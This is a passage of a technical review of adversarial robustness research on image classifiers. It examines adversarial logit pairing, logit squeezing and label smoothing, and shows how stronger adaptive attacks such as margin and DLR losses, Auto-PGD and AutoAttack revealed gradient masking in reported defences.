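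Engstrom and colleagues concluded that ALP was not robust under the threat model its designers had chosen. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that it might provide some robustness, particularly when combined with adversarial training, but much less than the original paper claimed. The conclusions differ largely because the two studies tested different networks. Engstrom and colleagues tested one network, trained on ImageNet with a clean classification loss. The most similar networks in the other study, trained on Tiny ImageNet with a clean classification loss and targeted inner attacks, also lost almost all their accuracy under attack. The remaining gains in robustness came from settings that Engstrom and colleagues did not examine, with either a simpler dataset or a classification loss that included perturbed images.

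*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) re-tested ALP and found a similar split between datasets. An ALP network on CIFAR-10 kept 39.8% accuracy under PGD and 37.7% under AutoAttack, while one on ImageNet kept 0.4% and 0.0%. The two attacks gave similar results on CIFAR-10, and AutoAttack includes a component that uses no gradients, so it is hard to attribute all of that accuracy to gradient masking. The ImageNet network still had 34.7% accuracy under SPSA and 55.7% on PGD images made for another network, almost the same as its 56.2% on clean images, so it would have seemed fairly robust if tested only with those black-box attacks.

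Neither group in 2018 attacked the networks behind the 27.9% figure. When Engstrom and colleagues sent their result to the designers of ALP, the designers acknowledged it but replied that the paper's numbers came from different models, which they had not released and were still investigating. The released network was a ResNet-50 that worked on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, while the 27.9% figure was for Inception v3, which was designed for 299 by 299 pictures. The original models may therefore have been more robust than the released one. But the only support for the 27.9% figure was a ten-step attack, and the released models had also looked robust until someone ran the attack for longer.

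The paper's publication record is also confusing. Xie and colleagues cite it as a NIPS 2018 paper and say that its claimed robustness is "subject to controversy". Mosbach and colleagues, who presented their results at a workshop of that conference, cite only the preprint. By 2019 other researchers had largely settled on a verdict. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) states that ALP "was bypassed" and that its value against adversaries was unclear.

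The same work nevertheless found that ALP made a classifier's predictions more stable over sequences of images that change gradually through noise, blur, weather effects or digital processing. A publicly available Tiny ImageNet network fine-tuned with ALP had a flip rate, the frequency with which the top prediction changes from one image to the next, about 41% lower than the comparison network's. The flip rate reflects typical small changes, but an attacker needs only one change that causes an error. A pairing penalty can therefore make the logits steadier over most of the allowed region and still leave adversarial points that an attack with many steps can find.

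### Adversarial training on ImageNet without pairing

At the end of 2018, Xie and colleagues showed that adversarial training on ImageNet did not need a further ingredient. The case for ALP had also rested on adversarial training reaching only 3.9%, which made one seem necessary. Xie and colleagues proposed layers that smooth out noise in a network's features, but they first trained ordinary ResNets as a baseline, with neither those layers nor a pairing loss.

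Their inner attack took 30 steps with a budget of 16/255, and they perturbed every image in the classification loss, so each update took about thirty times as much computation as in ordinary training. On 128 GPUs, with 4,096 images per batch, training took about 38 hours for ResNet-101 and 52 for ResNet-152. Under a ten-step targeted attack, ResNet-101 kept 49.7% accuracy and ResNet-152 kept 52.5%. Kannan and colleagues had reported 30.2% for ALP on an architecture also called ResNet-101.

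Xie and colleagues extended the attack to 2,000 steps, by the end of which it was gaining very little. The accuracy of the ResNet-152 fell by 13 points to 39.2%, which shows that ten steps were too few even for a network whose gradients were useful to the attack, but the network kept most of its accuracy. They cautioned that their system and ALP differed in architecture and implementation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the pairing loss. Their baseline also had lower clean accuracy, 62.3% against the 72% reported for ALP. The comparison does show that plain adversarial training, with a stronger inner attack, perturbed images throughout and much more computation, could achieve what Kannan and colleagues had attributed to pairing, so its failure in the original comparison was not a limit of the method.

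## What a penalty on logits does to a classifier, 2018 to 2019

A pairing loss measures the distance between two images' logits, but an attack's success depends on which logit is largest. A network can therefore lower its pairing loss by scaling down all its logits, without changing any decision. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, found that ALP does shrink a network's logits, and that penalising the size of the logits directly, without pairing, recovered slightly more than half of ALP's measured gain over adversarial training. It was less clear whether smaller logits made a network more robust or only harder to attack in a few steps.

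### How small the distance has to be

A perturbation cannot change the decision if it moves the logits by less than $m(x)/\sqrt{2}$, where $m(x)$ is the margin on the clean image. To see why, write $\Delta = z(x') - z(x)$ for the change in the logits. The lead of the correct class $y$ over a wrong class $j$ changes by $\Delta_y - \Delta_j$, and

$$|\Delta_y - \Delta_j| \;\le\; |\Delta_y| + |\Delta_j| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\Delta_y^2 + \Delta_j^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert.$$

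The correct logit's lead was at least $m(x)$ on the clean image, so it stays positive. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ comes from the worst case, in which the correct logit falls and one wrong logit rises by the same amount. With clean logits of (2, 0), the margin is 2 and the limit is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. A change of (−1, +1) has exactly that length and produces a tie. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Adding 10 to both logits moves the logit vector by about 14 without changing the decision, so a pairing loss also penalises harmless changes.

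Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved a form of this condition that yields certificates. If the network has Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that its logits never move by more than $L$ times the Euclidean size of the change to the image, then no perturbation smaller than $m(x)/(\sqrt{2}L)$ can change the network's prediction.

They also gave a version for features followed by a linear layer, in which the features must move by less than $(z_y(x) - z_j(x))/\lVert w_y - w_j \rVert$ for every wrong class $j$.

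A small, provable value of $L$ is hard to find. For an ordinarily trained small network, the provable value that Tsuzuku and colleagues computed was about 40 times their estimate from the network's gradients, so the certified perturbations were correspondingly small. Their training method therefore adds $\sqrt{2}\,cL$ to every wrong logit, where $c$ is the desired size of the protected region, which pushes the network's margins to be large relative to $L$. A pairing loss does not compare the margins with $L$.

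### The same decisions at a hundredth of the loss

In a two-class example of what can go wrong, the first class is correct, but an attack changes the logits from (2, 0) to (−0.2, 0.2), so the classifier picks the wrong class. The second column of figures shows the same logits multiplied by 0.1.

| | Original logits | Logits × 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (2, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| Perturbed image | (−0.2, 0.2) | (−0.02, 0.02) |
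| Half the squared distance | 2.44 | 0.0244 |
| Distance | 2.21 | 0.221 |
| Margin divided by $\sqrt{2}$ | 1.41 | 0.141 |
| Cross-entropy, clean image | 0.127 | 0.598 |
| Cross-entropy, perturbed image | 0.913 | 0.713 |

The pairing loss falls by a factor of 100, but the attack still succeeds. The distance exceeds the safe limit by 56% in both columns because the margin has shrunk as much as the distance.

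Shrinking the logits raises the classification loss on the clean image, because the network becomes less confident in the correct answer. But it lowers the loss on the perturbed image, because the network also becomes less confident in its mistake. If the two images count equally in the classification loss and the pairing loss has a weight of 0.5, the total falls from 1.74 to 0.67. Training would favour the smaller logits, although the network is exactly as vulnerable as before. Tsuzuku and colleagues made the same objection to defences that limit only the Lipschitz constant, which a scaling layer at the output can reduce without changing any prediction.

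A penalty on features is even easier to satisfy by scaling them down. Dividing the last hidden layer's outputs by ten and multiplying the linear layer's weights by ten leaves the logits and the classification loss unchanged, but reduces the squared distance between features by a factor of 100. Only another part of the training, such as a penalty on large weights, would discourage this.

### The gradient of the pairing loss

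Kannan and colleagues introduced clean logit pairing as a control, to see what the penalty did without adversarial images, and were surprised by how well it worked. They guessed that it made the network produce smaller logits, which discouraged overconfidence, and they devised logit squeezing to test this idea.

Summers and Dinneen extended this explanation to ALP. For one class $c$, the pairing loss and its gradients are

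$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_c(x) - z_c(x')\big)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial D}{\partial z_c(x)} = z_c(x) - z_c(x'), \qquad \frac{\partial D}{\partial z_c(x')} = z_c(x') - z_c(x).$$

A successful attack normally lowers the correct logit and raises the wrong ones. Gradient descent on $D$ then counteracts these changes in the perturbed image's logits, but it also lowers the clean image's correct logit and raises its wrong ones.

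The classification loss on perturbed images already pushes their logits in the right direction, and Summers and Dinneen noted that this loss is typically about ten times as large as the pairing loss. They concluded that the main new effect of pairing is to reduce the correct class's lead on the clean image. Logit squeezing has a similar effect.

Their second argument concerns scale. If all the logits share a factor $\gamma$, the loss and its derivative become

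$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\big(z_c(x) - z_c(x')\big)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial D}{\partial \gamma} = \gamma\,\big(z_c(x) - z_c(x')\big)^2.$$

Unless the two logits are equal, the derivative has the same sign as $\gamma$, so gradient descent moves $\gamma$ towards zero. With no other loss, $\gamma = 0$ would be a perfect solution. The classification loss prevents this because it can be low only when the logits of different classes differ. Only an experiment can measure how strongly the penalty pushes $\gamma$ towards zero.

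### How much of ALP's gain came from smaller logits

Summers and Dinneen trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03, slightly under 8/255. On clean test images, the variance of the logits was 8.31 after plain adversarial training and 4.02 after ALP, so their standard deviation was about 30% smaller. The logits on adversarial images changed similarly.

They then added logit squeezing to adversarial training without pairing. At the best strength, squeezing gave slightly more than half of ALP's improvement under ten-step PGD. Adding squeezing to ALP lowered accuracy at every strength they tried, probably because the pairing loss had already shrunk the logits enough.

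This is good evidence that ALP works partly through logit size. But rescaling the logits alone changes no decision, so any real gain in robustness must come from other changes that the penalty causes during training. The results of the ten-step attack could not show whether the penalty had caused such changes or had only made the loss harder to maximise.

Summers and Dinneen also separated the two effects in the loss itself. Expanding the squared distance gives

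$$\lVert z(x) - z(x') \rVert^2 = \lVert z(x) \rVert^2 - 2\,z(x)\cdot z(x') + \lVert z(x') \rVert^2,$$

where the first and last terms penalise size and only the middle one compares the two images. They replaced the middle term with a cross-entropy between the two sets of output probabilities and gave the size penalty its own weight. Under ten-step PGD, this raised accuracy by 1.9 points over ALP and 5.6 over adversarial training.

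### The case for ALP on small datasets

Summers and Dinneen argued that the collapse of ALP on ImageNet did not refute its gains on smaller datasets. Kannan and colleagues had reported that ALP raised accuracy under PGD from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN. To test whether such gains would last, Summers and Dinneen attacked their own CIFAR-10 networks with SPSA and with 1,000 steps of PGD, the same number that had broken ALP on ImageNet. Their combined method uses the separated loss, mixup and label smoothing.

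| Training method | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Label smoothing | 86.9% | 41.7% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 46.1% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| ALP | 74.0% | 49.1% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Combined method | 68.5% | 51.4% | 51.1% | 47.9% |

ALP's accuracy fell by less than one point when the attack went from 10 to 1,000 steps, whereas on ImageNet it had collapsed. ALP and the adversarial training baseline both used only perturbed images in the classification loss, so ALP's gain of about three points did not come from compensating for a batch that was half clean images. Mosbach and colleagues had found no such gain when training only on perturbed images, but their perturbation budget was roughly twice as large.

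SPSA reduced ALP's lead to 0.7 points, or seven of the 1,000 images tested, which is too few to show a real advantage. Summers and Dinneen acknowledged that ALP and their combined method were probably masking gradients in a way that even 1,000 steps of PGD did not reveal, but they considered the remaining lead a real gain. That claim is more plausible for the combined method, which led adversarial training by 2.5 points under SPSA but lost 7.3 points on clean images.

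The attacks on the two other datasets, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, ran for at most 20 steps. Under these attacks, ALP was 2.3 points more accurate than adversarial training on CIFAR-100 and 0.6 points more accurate on SVHN, but it lost 5.3 and 2.8 points of clean accuracy.

### Label smoothing as a defence

Label smoothing changes only the targets in the classification loss. With $C$ classes and smoothing strength $s$, the target probability is $1-s$ for the correct class and $s/(C-1)$ for each of the others. Ordinary cross-entropy always rewards a larger margin, so it has no finite optimum, as Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, prove for a network flexible enough to fit any labels. Label smoothing and logit squeezing both make the optimal logits finite. With smoothing, the best margin is the one that reproduces the target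 probabilities:

$$m^* = \log\frac{(1-s)(C-1)}{s}.$$

For ten classes and $s = 0.75$, this is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. Summers and Dinneen trained a network at this strength, and its logits had a range of about 1.2, compared with about 20 after ordinary training.

The 41.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD was high for a network that was trained without adversarial images and lost only half a point of accuracy on clean ones. Even $s = 0.01$ raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.1% to 38.3%. But the effect was specific to CIFAR-10. With label smoothing, accuracy under ten-step PGD was only 0.9% on CIFAR-100 and 4.4% on SVHN. Even on CIFAR-10, most of the gain disappeared when the attack ran for 1,000 steps. Summers and Dinneen concluded that smoothing mainly makes adversarial examples harder to find, but they could not explain how.

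### Smoothing and squeezing with Gaussian noise

*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* makes a stronger case for these penalties as a cheap replacement for adversarial training. It starts from a linear approximation of the network. A one-step attack with budget $\epsilon$ lowers the lead of class $y$ over class $j$ by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute differences between the two logits' gradients. The budget needed to change the decision is therefore about

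$$\epsilon_j \approx \frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j \rVert_1}.$$

Multiplying all the logits by a constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so this estimate stays the same, as it should. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the estimated accuracy under a one-step attack was 55.0%, and the measured accuracy was 56.2%.

Adversarial training shrank both the numerator (the margin) and the denominator (the gradient difference), but it shrank the denominator much more. This suggested that forcing the logits to be small might also shrink the gradients. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) likewise attributes the benefit of smoothing to a smaller difference between gradients, at least against gradient-based attacks. This reasoning holds only if the margin shrinks less than the gradients do.

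On MNIST, label smoothing alone left 0% accuracy under 40-step PGD, because the smaller margin cancelled the benefit of the smaller gradients. Accuracy was about 12% with Gaussian noise alone and 76.8% with both. The proposed explanation is that a penalty applied only to clean images flattens the network only near those images, and that noise extends the effect to the altered images an attacker would use. The 76.8% may overstate the network's robustness, because 40-step PGD had also made the MNIST network that Mosbach and colleagues trained with logit squeezing look far more robust than it was.

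On CIFAR-10, a network trained with logit squeezing and noise kept 49.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 46.9% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. It was also about three points more accurate on clean images and took roughly a quarter of the computation to train. Its accuracy fell to 40.9% when the attack ran for 1,000 steps, and *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* acknowledges that the network was then less robust than the adversarially trained one.

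On CIFAR-100, a network trained with logit squeezing kept 26.0% accuracy after 200 attack steps, against 16.5% for adversarial training. The comparison is weak because the adversarial training used an inner attack of only two steps.

### Later tests

In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested much heavier smoothing without added noise. Their CIFAR-10 network had 94.7% accuracy on clean images and 74.8% under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 51.2% under PGD for an adversarially trained network. One of AutoAttack's two PGD variants, which adjusts its step size as it runs, cut the smoothed network's accuracy to 6.9%. An attack with 20 restarts, each from a starting point chosen to vary the logits, cut it to 0.15%. The adversarially trained network kept about 49% accuracy under both attacks.

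Adversarial images made for an ordinarily trained network lowered the smoothed network's accuracy to 8.2%, so this black-box attack was far more effective than white-box PGD. Summers and Dinneen had reported 66.7% in a similar test and recommended smoothing as a black-box defence. Their black-box attack was probably weak, since even an ordinary network kept 26.8% accuracy on images made for another ordinary network.

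Kanai and colleagues provide the best evidence for the penalties. Under the gradient-free Square Attack, their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 had 20.1% accuracy when trained with squeezing and 27.6% with smoothing, compared with 0.3% with neither. They concluded that the penalties do more than obscure gradients. However, each attack had only 5,000 queries, so these figures are upper bounds that may be far above the true robust accuracy. The near-zero result of Fu and colleagues makes this likely for heavy smoothing.

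Kanai and colleagues also tested whether small logits are enough to make a network robust. They limited the logits by passing them through a hyperbolic tangent, whose output stays between −1 and 1, and multiplying the result by a constant. The networks remained vulnerable because the values entering the function could still grow large. They considered it an open question why small logits sometimes help.

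Label smoothing and logit squeezing add little when the training images are adversarial. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) found in *Imbalanced Gradients* that label smoothing raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD from 45.3% to 51.2%. The apparent gain disappeared under an attack that starts by following the correct logit or the largest wrong logit separately, where the same two networks had 44.7% and 44.5%. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately reproduced the problem by using label smoothing to create gradient masking in a network trained on one-step attacks. In the Square Attack tests of Kanai and colleagues, adding either penalty to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy by at most 1.1 points, with one training run per setting.

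## How attacks are fitted to a regularised model, 2016 to 2020

Ma and colleagues removed the apparent gain from label smoothing by changing what the attack maximised, while keeping the model and the perturbation budget fixed. Anyone who evaluates a model trained with an unusual loss must also choose what the attack should maximise, and the standard cross-entropy loss may be a poor choice. Tramèr and colleagues start by suspecting this whenever a defence changes the training loss. Their study of thirteen defences is also a practical guide to building a better attack, because it records the early hypotheses and failed attempts behind each result.

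### Adding the penalty to the attack

For a pairing defence, the obvious adaptation is to maximise everything that training minimised:

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)}\; L(\theta, x', y) + \lambda\, D\big(z(x),\, z(x')\big).$$

Using the defence's own formula does not by itself make this attack adaptive, because the second term plays no part in the decision. At test time the classifier computes the logits of one image and picks the largest, without a clean copy to compare them with.

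An attack can therefore raise $D$ without causing an error. Suppose the clean logits are (2, 0), the first class is correct, and the budget allows two perturbed images. The first has logits (12, 0), so the classifier gives the correct class a higher probability than it did on the clean image. The second has logits (0.9, 1.1), which is an error. The squared distance from the clean logits is 100 for the first image and 2.42 for the second, while the cross-entropy losses are almost 0 and about 0.80. For any $\lambda$ above about 0.008, the combined loss is higher for the correctly classified image.

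The penalty is also a poor guide at the start of the search. The gradient of a squared distance is proportional to $z(x') - z(x)$, so it is zero at the clean image. From a random starting point, the penalty only amplifies whatever change the noise caused.

Tramèr and colleagues advise evaluators to keep an attack as close as possible to plain gradient descent on a suitable loss, and to add terms only when simpler attacks fail. They attacked a detector that rejected an image if noise changed the classifier's prediction too much, or if an attack needed too many steps to change it. Its designers had tested it with an attack whose loss summed four terms, only one of which had an adjustable weight, and the classification term probably outweighed the rest. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran ordinary PGD, then searched the line between the original image and its adversarial copy for a point that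 passed both tests. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the adversarial images.

An extra term in the attack's loss is justified when it measures something that affects the output at test time, such as a detector's score, or the distance to a class centre if the classifier chooses the nearest centre. The distance between a clean image and its perturbed copy has no such effect.

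### Consistent losses

Tramèr and colleagues call an attack loss *consistent* if a higher value always means a stronger attack. A loss is inconsistent if an optimiser that always finds the highest loss within the budget could still return a correctly classified image when adversarial examples exist. More steps or restarts will not fix this. The combined loss above is inconsistent.

Tramèr and colleagues initially expected one defence to withstand their attacks. It trained one detector for each class and predicted the class whose detector gave the highest score, unless that score was too low. The attack in the defence's original evaluation maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. Raising every detector's score by the same amount increases this loss but leaves the prediction unchanged.

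The improved attack aimed at one wrong class $t$ at a time. It first raised

$$h_t(x') - \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x'),$$

where $h_i$ is the score of detector $i$, until class $t$ had a small lead. It then raised $h_t$ alone, so that the defence would not reject the image. After trying every wrong class, the attacker kept the best result. With the rejection threshold set so that 5% of clean images failed it, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, below that of ordinary adversarial training. The attack did not reach 0%, but extending it to 200 steps and ten restarts gained only about one more point, and nothing in the defence's design suggested gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues therefore thought it unlikely that the accuracy would fall much further.

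With more than two classes, even cross-entropy is not strictly consistent, because it can be higher for a correctly classified image than for a misclassified one. If the correct class has a probability of 0.40 and two others have 0.30 each, the image is classified correctly with a loss of 0.92. If the correct class has 0.45 and one other class has 0.55, the image is misclassified, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would therefore select the first image over the second. The effect is usually small in practice, and cross-entropy and the margin loss described below typically give results within a few points of each other. A much larger gap suggests a numerical problem.

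### When the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

As explained earlier, the cross-entropy gradient weights the term for each wrong class $j$ by its probability $p_j$. If every wrong logit is at least $g$ below the correct one, then $p_j \le e^{-g}$, and

$$\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert \;\le\; e^{-g} \sum_{j \neq y} \lVert \nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y \rVert.$$

For a gap of 200, the factor $e^{-200}$ is about $1.4 \times 10^{-87}$. The 32-bit numbers that networks normally use cannot represent a positive value below about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds the factor to zero. The correct class gets a probability of exactly 1, the others get exactly 0, and every term of the gradient becomes zero. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so in exact arithmetic a gradient of size $10^{-87}$ would work as well as one of size 1. But the sign of zero is zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point.

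Problems begin at much smaller gaps. Croce and Hein write the same gradient as

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i.$$

In 32-bit arithmetic, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 once the gap exceeds about 17, which removes the first term. The other terms remain nonzero until the gap is near 100. In between, the attack still pushes the wrong logits up but no longer pushes the correct one down.

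Tramèr and colleagues found logit gaps of about 200 in one of the thirteen defences, which trained a network to place the features of each class near a fixed centre and used the negative distances to the centres as logits. The largest logit was usually near 0 and the rest near −200. Dividing all the logits by a large constant reduced accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%. This was a warning sign, because the rescaling changes no decision and so should not help an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the softmax and minimised the squared distance between the image's features and the centre of each wrong class in turn, which reduced accuracy to below 0.5%. The training loss was the right basis for the attack here because the classifier also uses those distances to decide.

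Croce and Hein showed the effect of logit scale on another CIFAR-10 network. With the original logits, the gradient was zero for almost every colour value, and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss was alone enough to give a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

Small gradients weaken attacks that use the gradient's size as well as its sign, even when nothing rounds to zero. Tramèr and colleagues note that the length of the cross-entropy gradient can be near 1 when a classifier is uncertain and $10^{-5}$ or less when it is confident. The code for the detector with the four-term attack left out the sign operation in PGD. At the same budget, this PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the margin loss.

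### Margin and ratio losses

The margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner introduced for attacks in 2017, is the margin with its sign reversed:

$$\ell_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y.$$

This loss is positive when the classifier is wrong and negative when it is right, so it is consistent. Its gradient is the difference between two logits' gradients, with no probability multiplying it, so a logit gap of 200 does not shrink it. Croce and Hein point out that the loss still scales with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too.

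Their alternative, the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss, divides the margin by another difference of logits:

$$\ell_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{\max_{j \neq y} z_j \;-\; z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ is the largest logit and $z_{(3)}$ the third largest. If every logit $z_i$ becomes $a z_i + c$, with $a$ positive, the constant $c$ cancels within each difference and $a$ cancels in the ratio. The loss therefore stays the same, as does the classifier's decision. In this example the first class is correct:

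| Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.41 | −1 | −0.5 |
| (20, 10, 0) | 0.00005 | −10 | −0.5 |
| (25, 15, 5) | 0.00005 | −10 | −0.5 |

For a correctly classified image, the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0. Its denominator gives a higher loss to images whose second-largest logit is close to the largest and well above the third, which steers the attack towards one particular wrong class.

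A targeted version replaces the largest wrong logit with that of a chosen class $t$, and needs a different denominator:

$$\ell_{\text{DLR},t} = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}.$$

With the original denominator, if the target ranked third, the numerator would be exactly the negative of the denominator. The loss would then be −1 whatever the logits, so the attack would have no gradient to follow.

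More recent work has continued to adjust the loss. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) observe that the margin loss is the sum of an untargeted and a targeted cross-entropy loss, since $-\log p_y + \log p_{\max} = z_{\max} - z_y$, where "max" marks the wrong class with the highest logit. They propose using the difference in probabilities, $p_{\max} - p_y$, and report that it outperforms earlier single attacks on the leading adversarially trained models. It would work poorly on a model with very large gaps between its logits. When the correct class's logit leads by 200, the difference in probabilities stays at −1 and its gradient vanishes, as the cross-entropy gradient does.

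### Matching the features of another image

An attack can also bypass the logits. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016), Sabour, Cao and colleagues created *feature adversaries*, images that look like one picture but have nearly the same hidden features as another. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the procedure. The attacker chooses a hidden layer, with activations $h_l$, and a guide image $x_t$ that the network puts in a different class, and then solves

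$$\min_{x'}\; \lVert h_l(x') - h_l(x_t) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty < \epsilon.$$

When Sabour and colleagues converted the resulting features back into pictures, the pictures resembled the guide image.

The later layers receive only these activations, so an exact match would produce the guide image's logits and the same result from any detector that relies on that layer or later ones. Since the loss involves no softmax, excessively large logits cannot mask its gradient. However, a feature adversary has to reproduce a whole vector, while misclassification requires only that one wrong logit exceed the correct one. A partial match may leave the decision unchanged.

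Tramèr and colleagues applied the same idea to logits to attack a detector that compared an image's logits with and without added noise. The original evaluation had reported a detection rate of 71.4%. When the attack matched the logits of a clean image from another class, it always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. Averaging the matching loss over the noise reduced the detection rate to 0%.

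A simpler attack also worked better against a generative classifier, which judges each class by how well it can reconstruct the input. The CIFAR-10 version of this defence worked on features from an existing network and combined three models, four scores, random sampling and a detector. An attack that matched one of the defence's internal outputs to that of another image succeeded 99% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues then matched only the features entering the defence, and this attack succeeded every time.

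A successful feature adversary is direct evidence against a defence's claim to keep clean and perturbed features close, because it shows that a change within the budget can move the features about as far as the distance between those of two photographs of different things. A failed attack is harder to interpret. Tramèr and colleagues note that it is hard to make an adversarially trained network reproduce the logits of an image from another class, so the method will probably do badly against such a network even when ordinary adversarial examples exist.

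### Step sizes and different optimisers

An attack needs an optimiser that can increase the loss, as well as a good loss function. Mosbach and colleagues searched a grid of step sizes and step counts for each model. Croce and Hein later developed Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size as it runs, so the evaluator sets only the number of iterations.

The first step is twice the budget, enough to carry a colour value from one end of its permitted range to the other. The algorithm reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints, which become more frequent. In a run of 100 iterations, they come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

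- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the search resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. Each step also includes a quarter of the previous step as momentum. The large early steps explore the allowed region, and the smaller later ones refine the best image found.

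Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with ordinary PGD on 43 models trained to withstand $L_\infty$ attacks. The table shows the models' average accuracy under each attack. The fixed-step column is for PGD with momentum and a step size of a quarter of the budget, which did best more often than the other fixed settings.

| Loss | PGD, fixed step | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.8% | 54.0% |
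| Margin | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| DLR | 50.5% | 48.5% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowered measured accuracy by four to six points, while the new step-size rule lowered it by one or two. The margin and DLR losses gave similar averages, but on individual models the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than five points lower. Auto-PGD did worse than fixed steps mainly on models where a constant step of twice the budget worked best. Croce and Hein liken PGD with such large steps to an informed random search, and suspect that those models had masked gradients.

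Sometimes the evaluator has to replace PGD altogether. One defence trained an ensemble of networks with a penalty that encouraged them to disagree about the wrong classes. The penalty seemed unlikely to mask gradients, but the reported accuracy of 48.4%, at a budget of 0.01, came from attacks of only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, which reduced accuracy to 26%. Using 50 steps reduced it to 20%, using 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%. They then used an attack that starts from a heavily distorted, misclassified image and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. A few repetitions of this attack reduced accuracy to 0%. The original evaluation used several attacks, but three of them were close variants of PGD and were likely to fail together.

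Another defence used an activation function that keeps the largest outputs of a layer and sets the others to zero. Tiny changes to an image alter which outputs are kept, so the gradient at one point barely predicts the loss a short distance away. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step. This reduced accuracy from the claimed 13.1% to 0%, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for a version that also used adversarial training.

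### The attack used during training

The 0.16% is far below what adversarial training achieves without the unusual activation function. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in a defence that discards random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. This defence kept 32% accuracy when combined with adversarial training, while the same architecture kept over 40% with adversarial training alone. The attack used during training was probably too weak for the modified network, so training did not include the images that a stronger attack would find.

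A further difficulty is that the value of a pairing loss depends on how far the inner attack gets. If the logits have grown until the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, the attack barely moves from its starting point and the two copies of the image stay nearly identical, which alone makes the pairing loss small. An evaluator should therefore check whether the inner attack could find adversarial examples, as well as building a stronger attack for the finished model.

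### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that needed no tuning for each new defence. AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, run once without a target.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, run once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image.
- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), aimed at the same number of classes. It looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, by treating the boundary between the correct class and the target as locally flat.
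- Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

The first three use 100 iterations per run. On CIFAR-10, nine targets cover every wrong class; on ImageNet, they cover nine out of 999.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 deterministic models from recent papers, most of them trained on CIFAR-10. They found lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one model. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the accuracy the model's designers had measured with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack.

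The argument for combining attacks is that each can fail badly when used alone. On the model where it did worst, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy 89 points higher than the best of the four attacks did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, but less than 12 for Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss. Square Attack found lower accuracy than published for only 17 of the 49 models, but these included all nine on MNIST.

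Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. Tramèr and colleagues tested four of the same defences, and on two of them their own attacks succeeded completely while AutoAttack succeeded only partly. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to defences that reject suspicious images. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic tool can replace an attack designed by hand, because for any attack someone can build a defence that blocks it without being robust.

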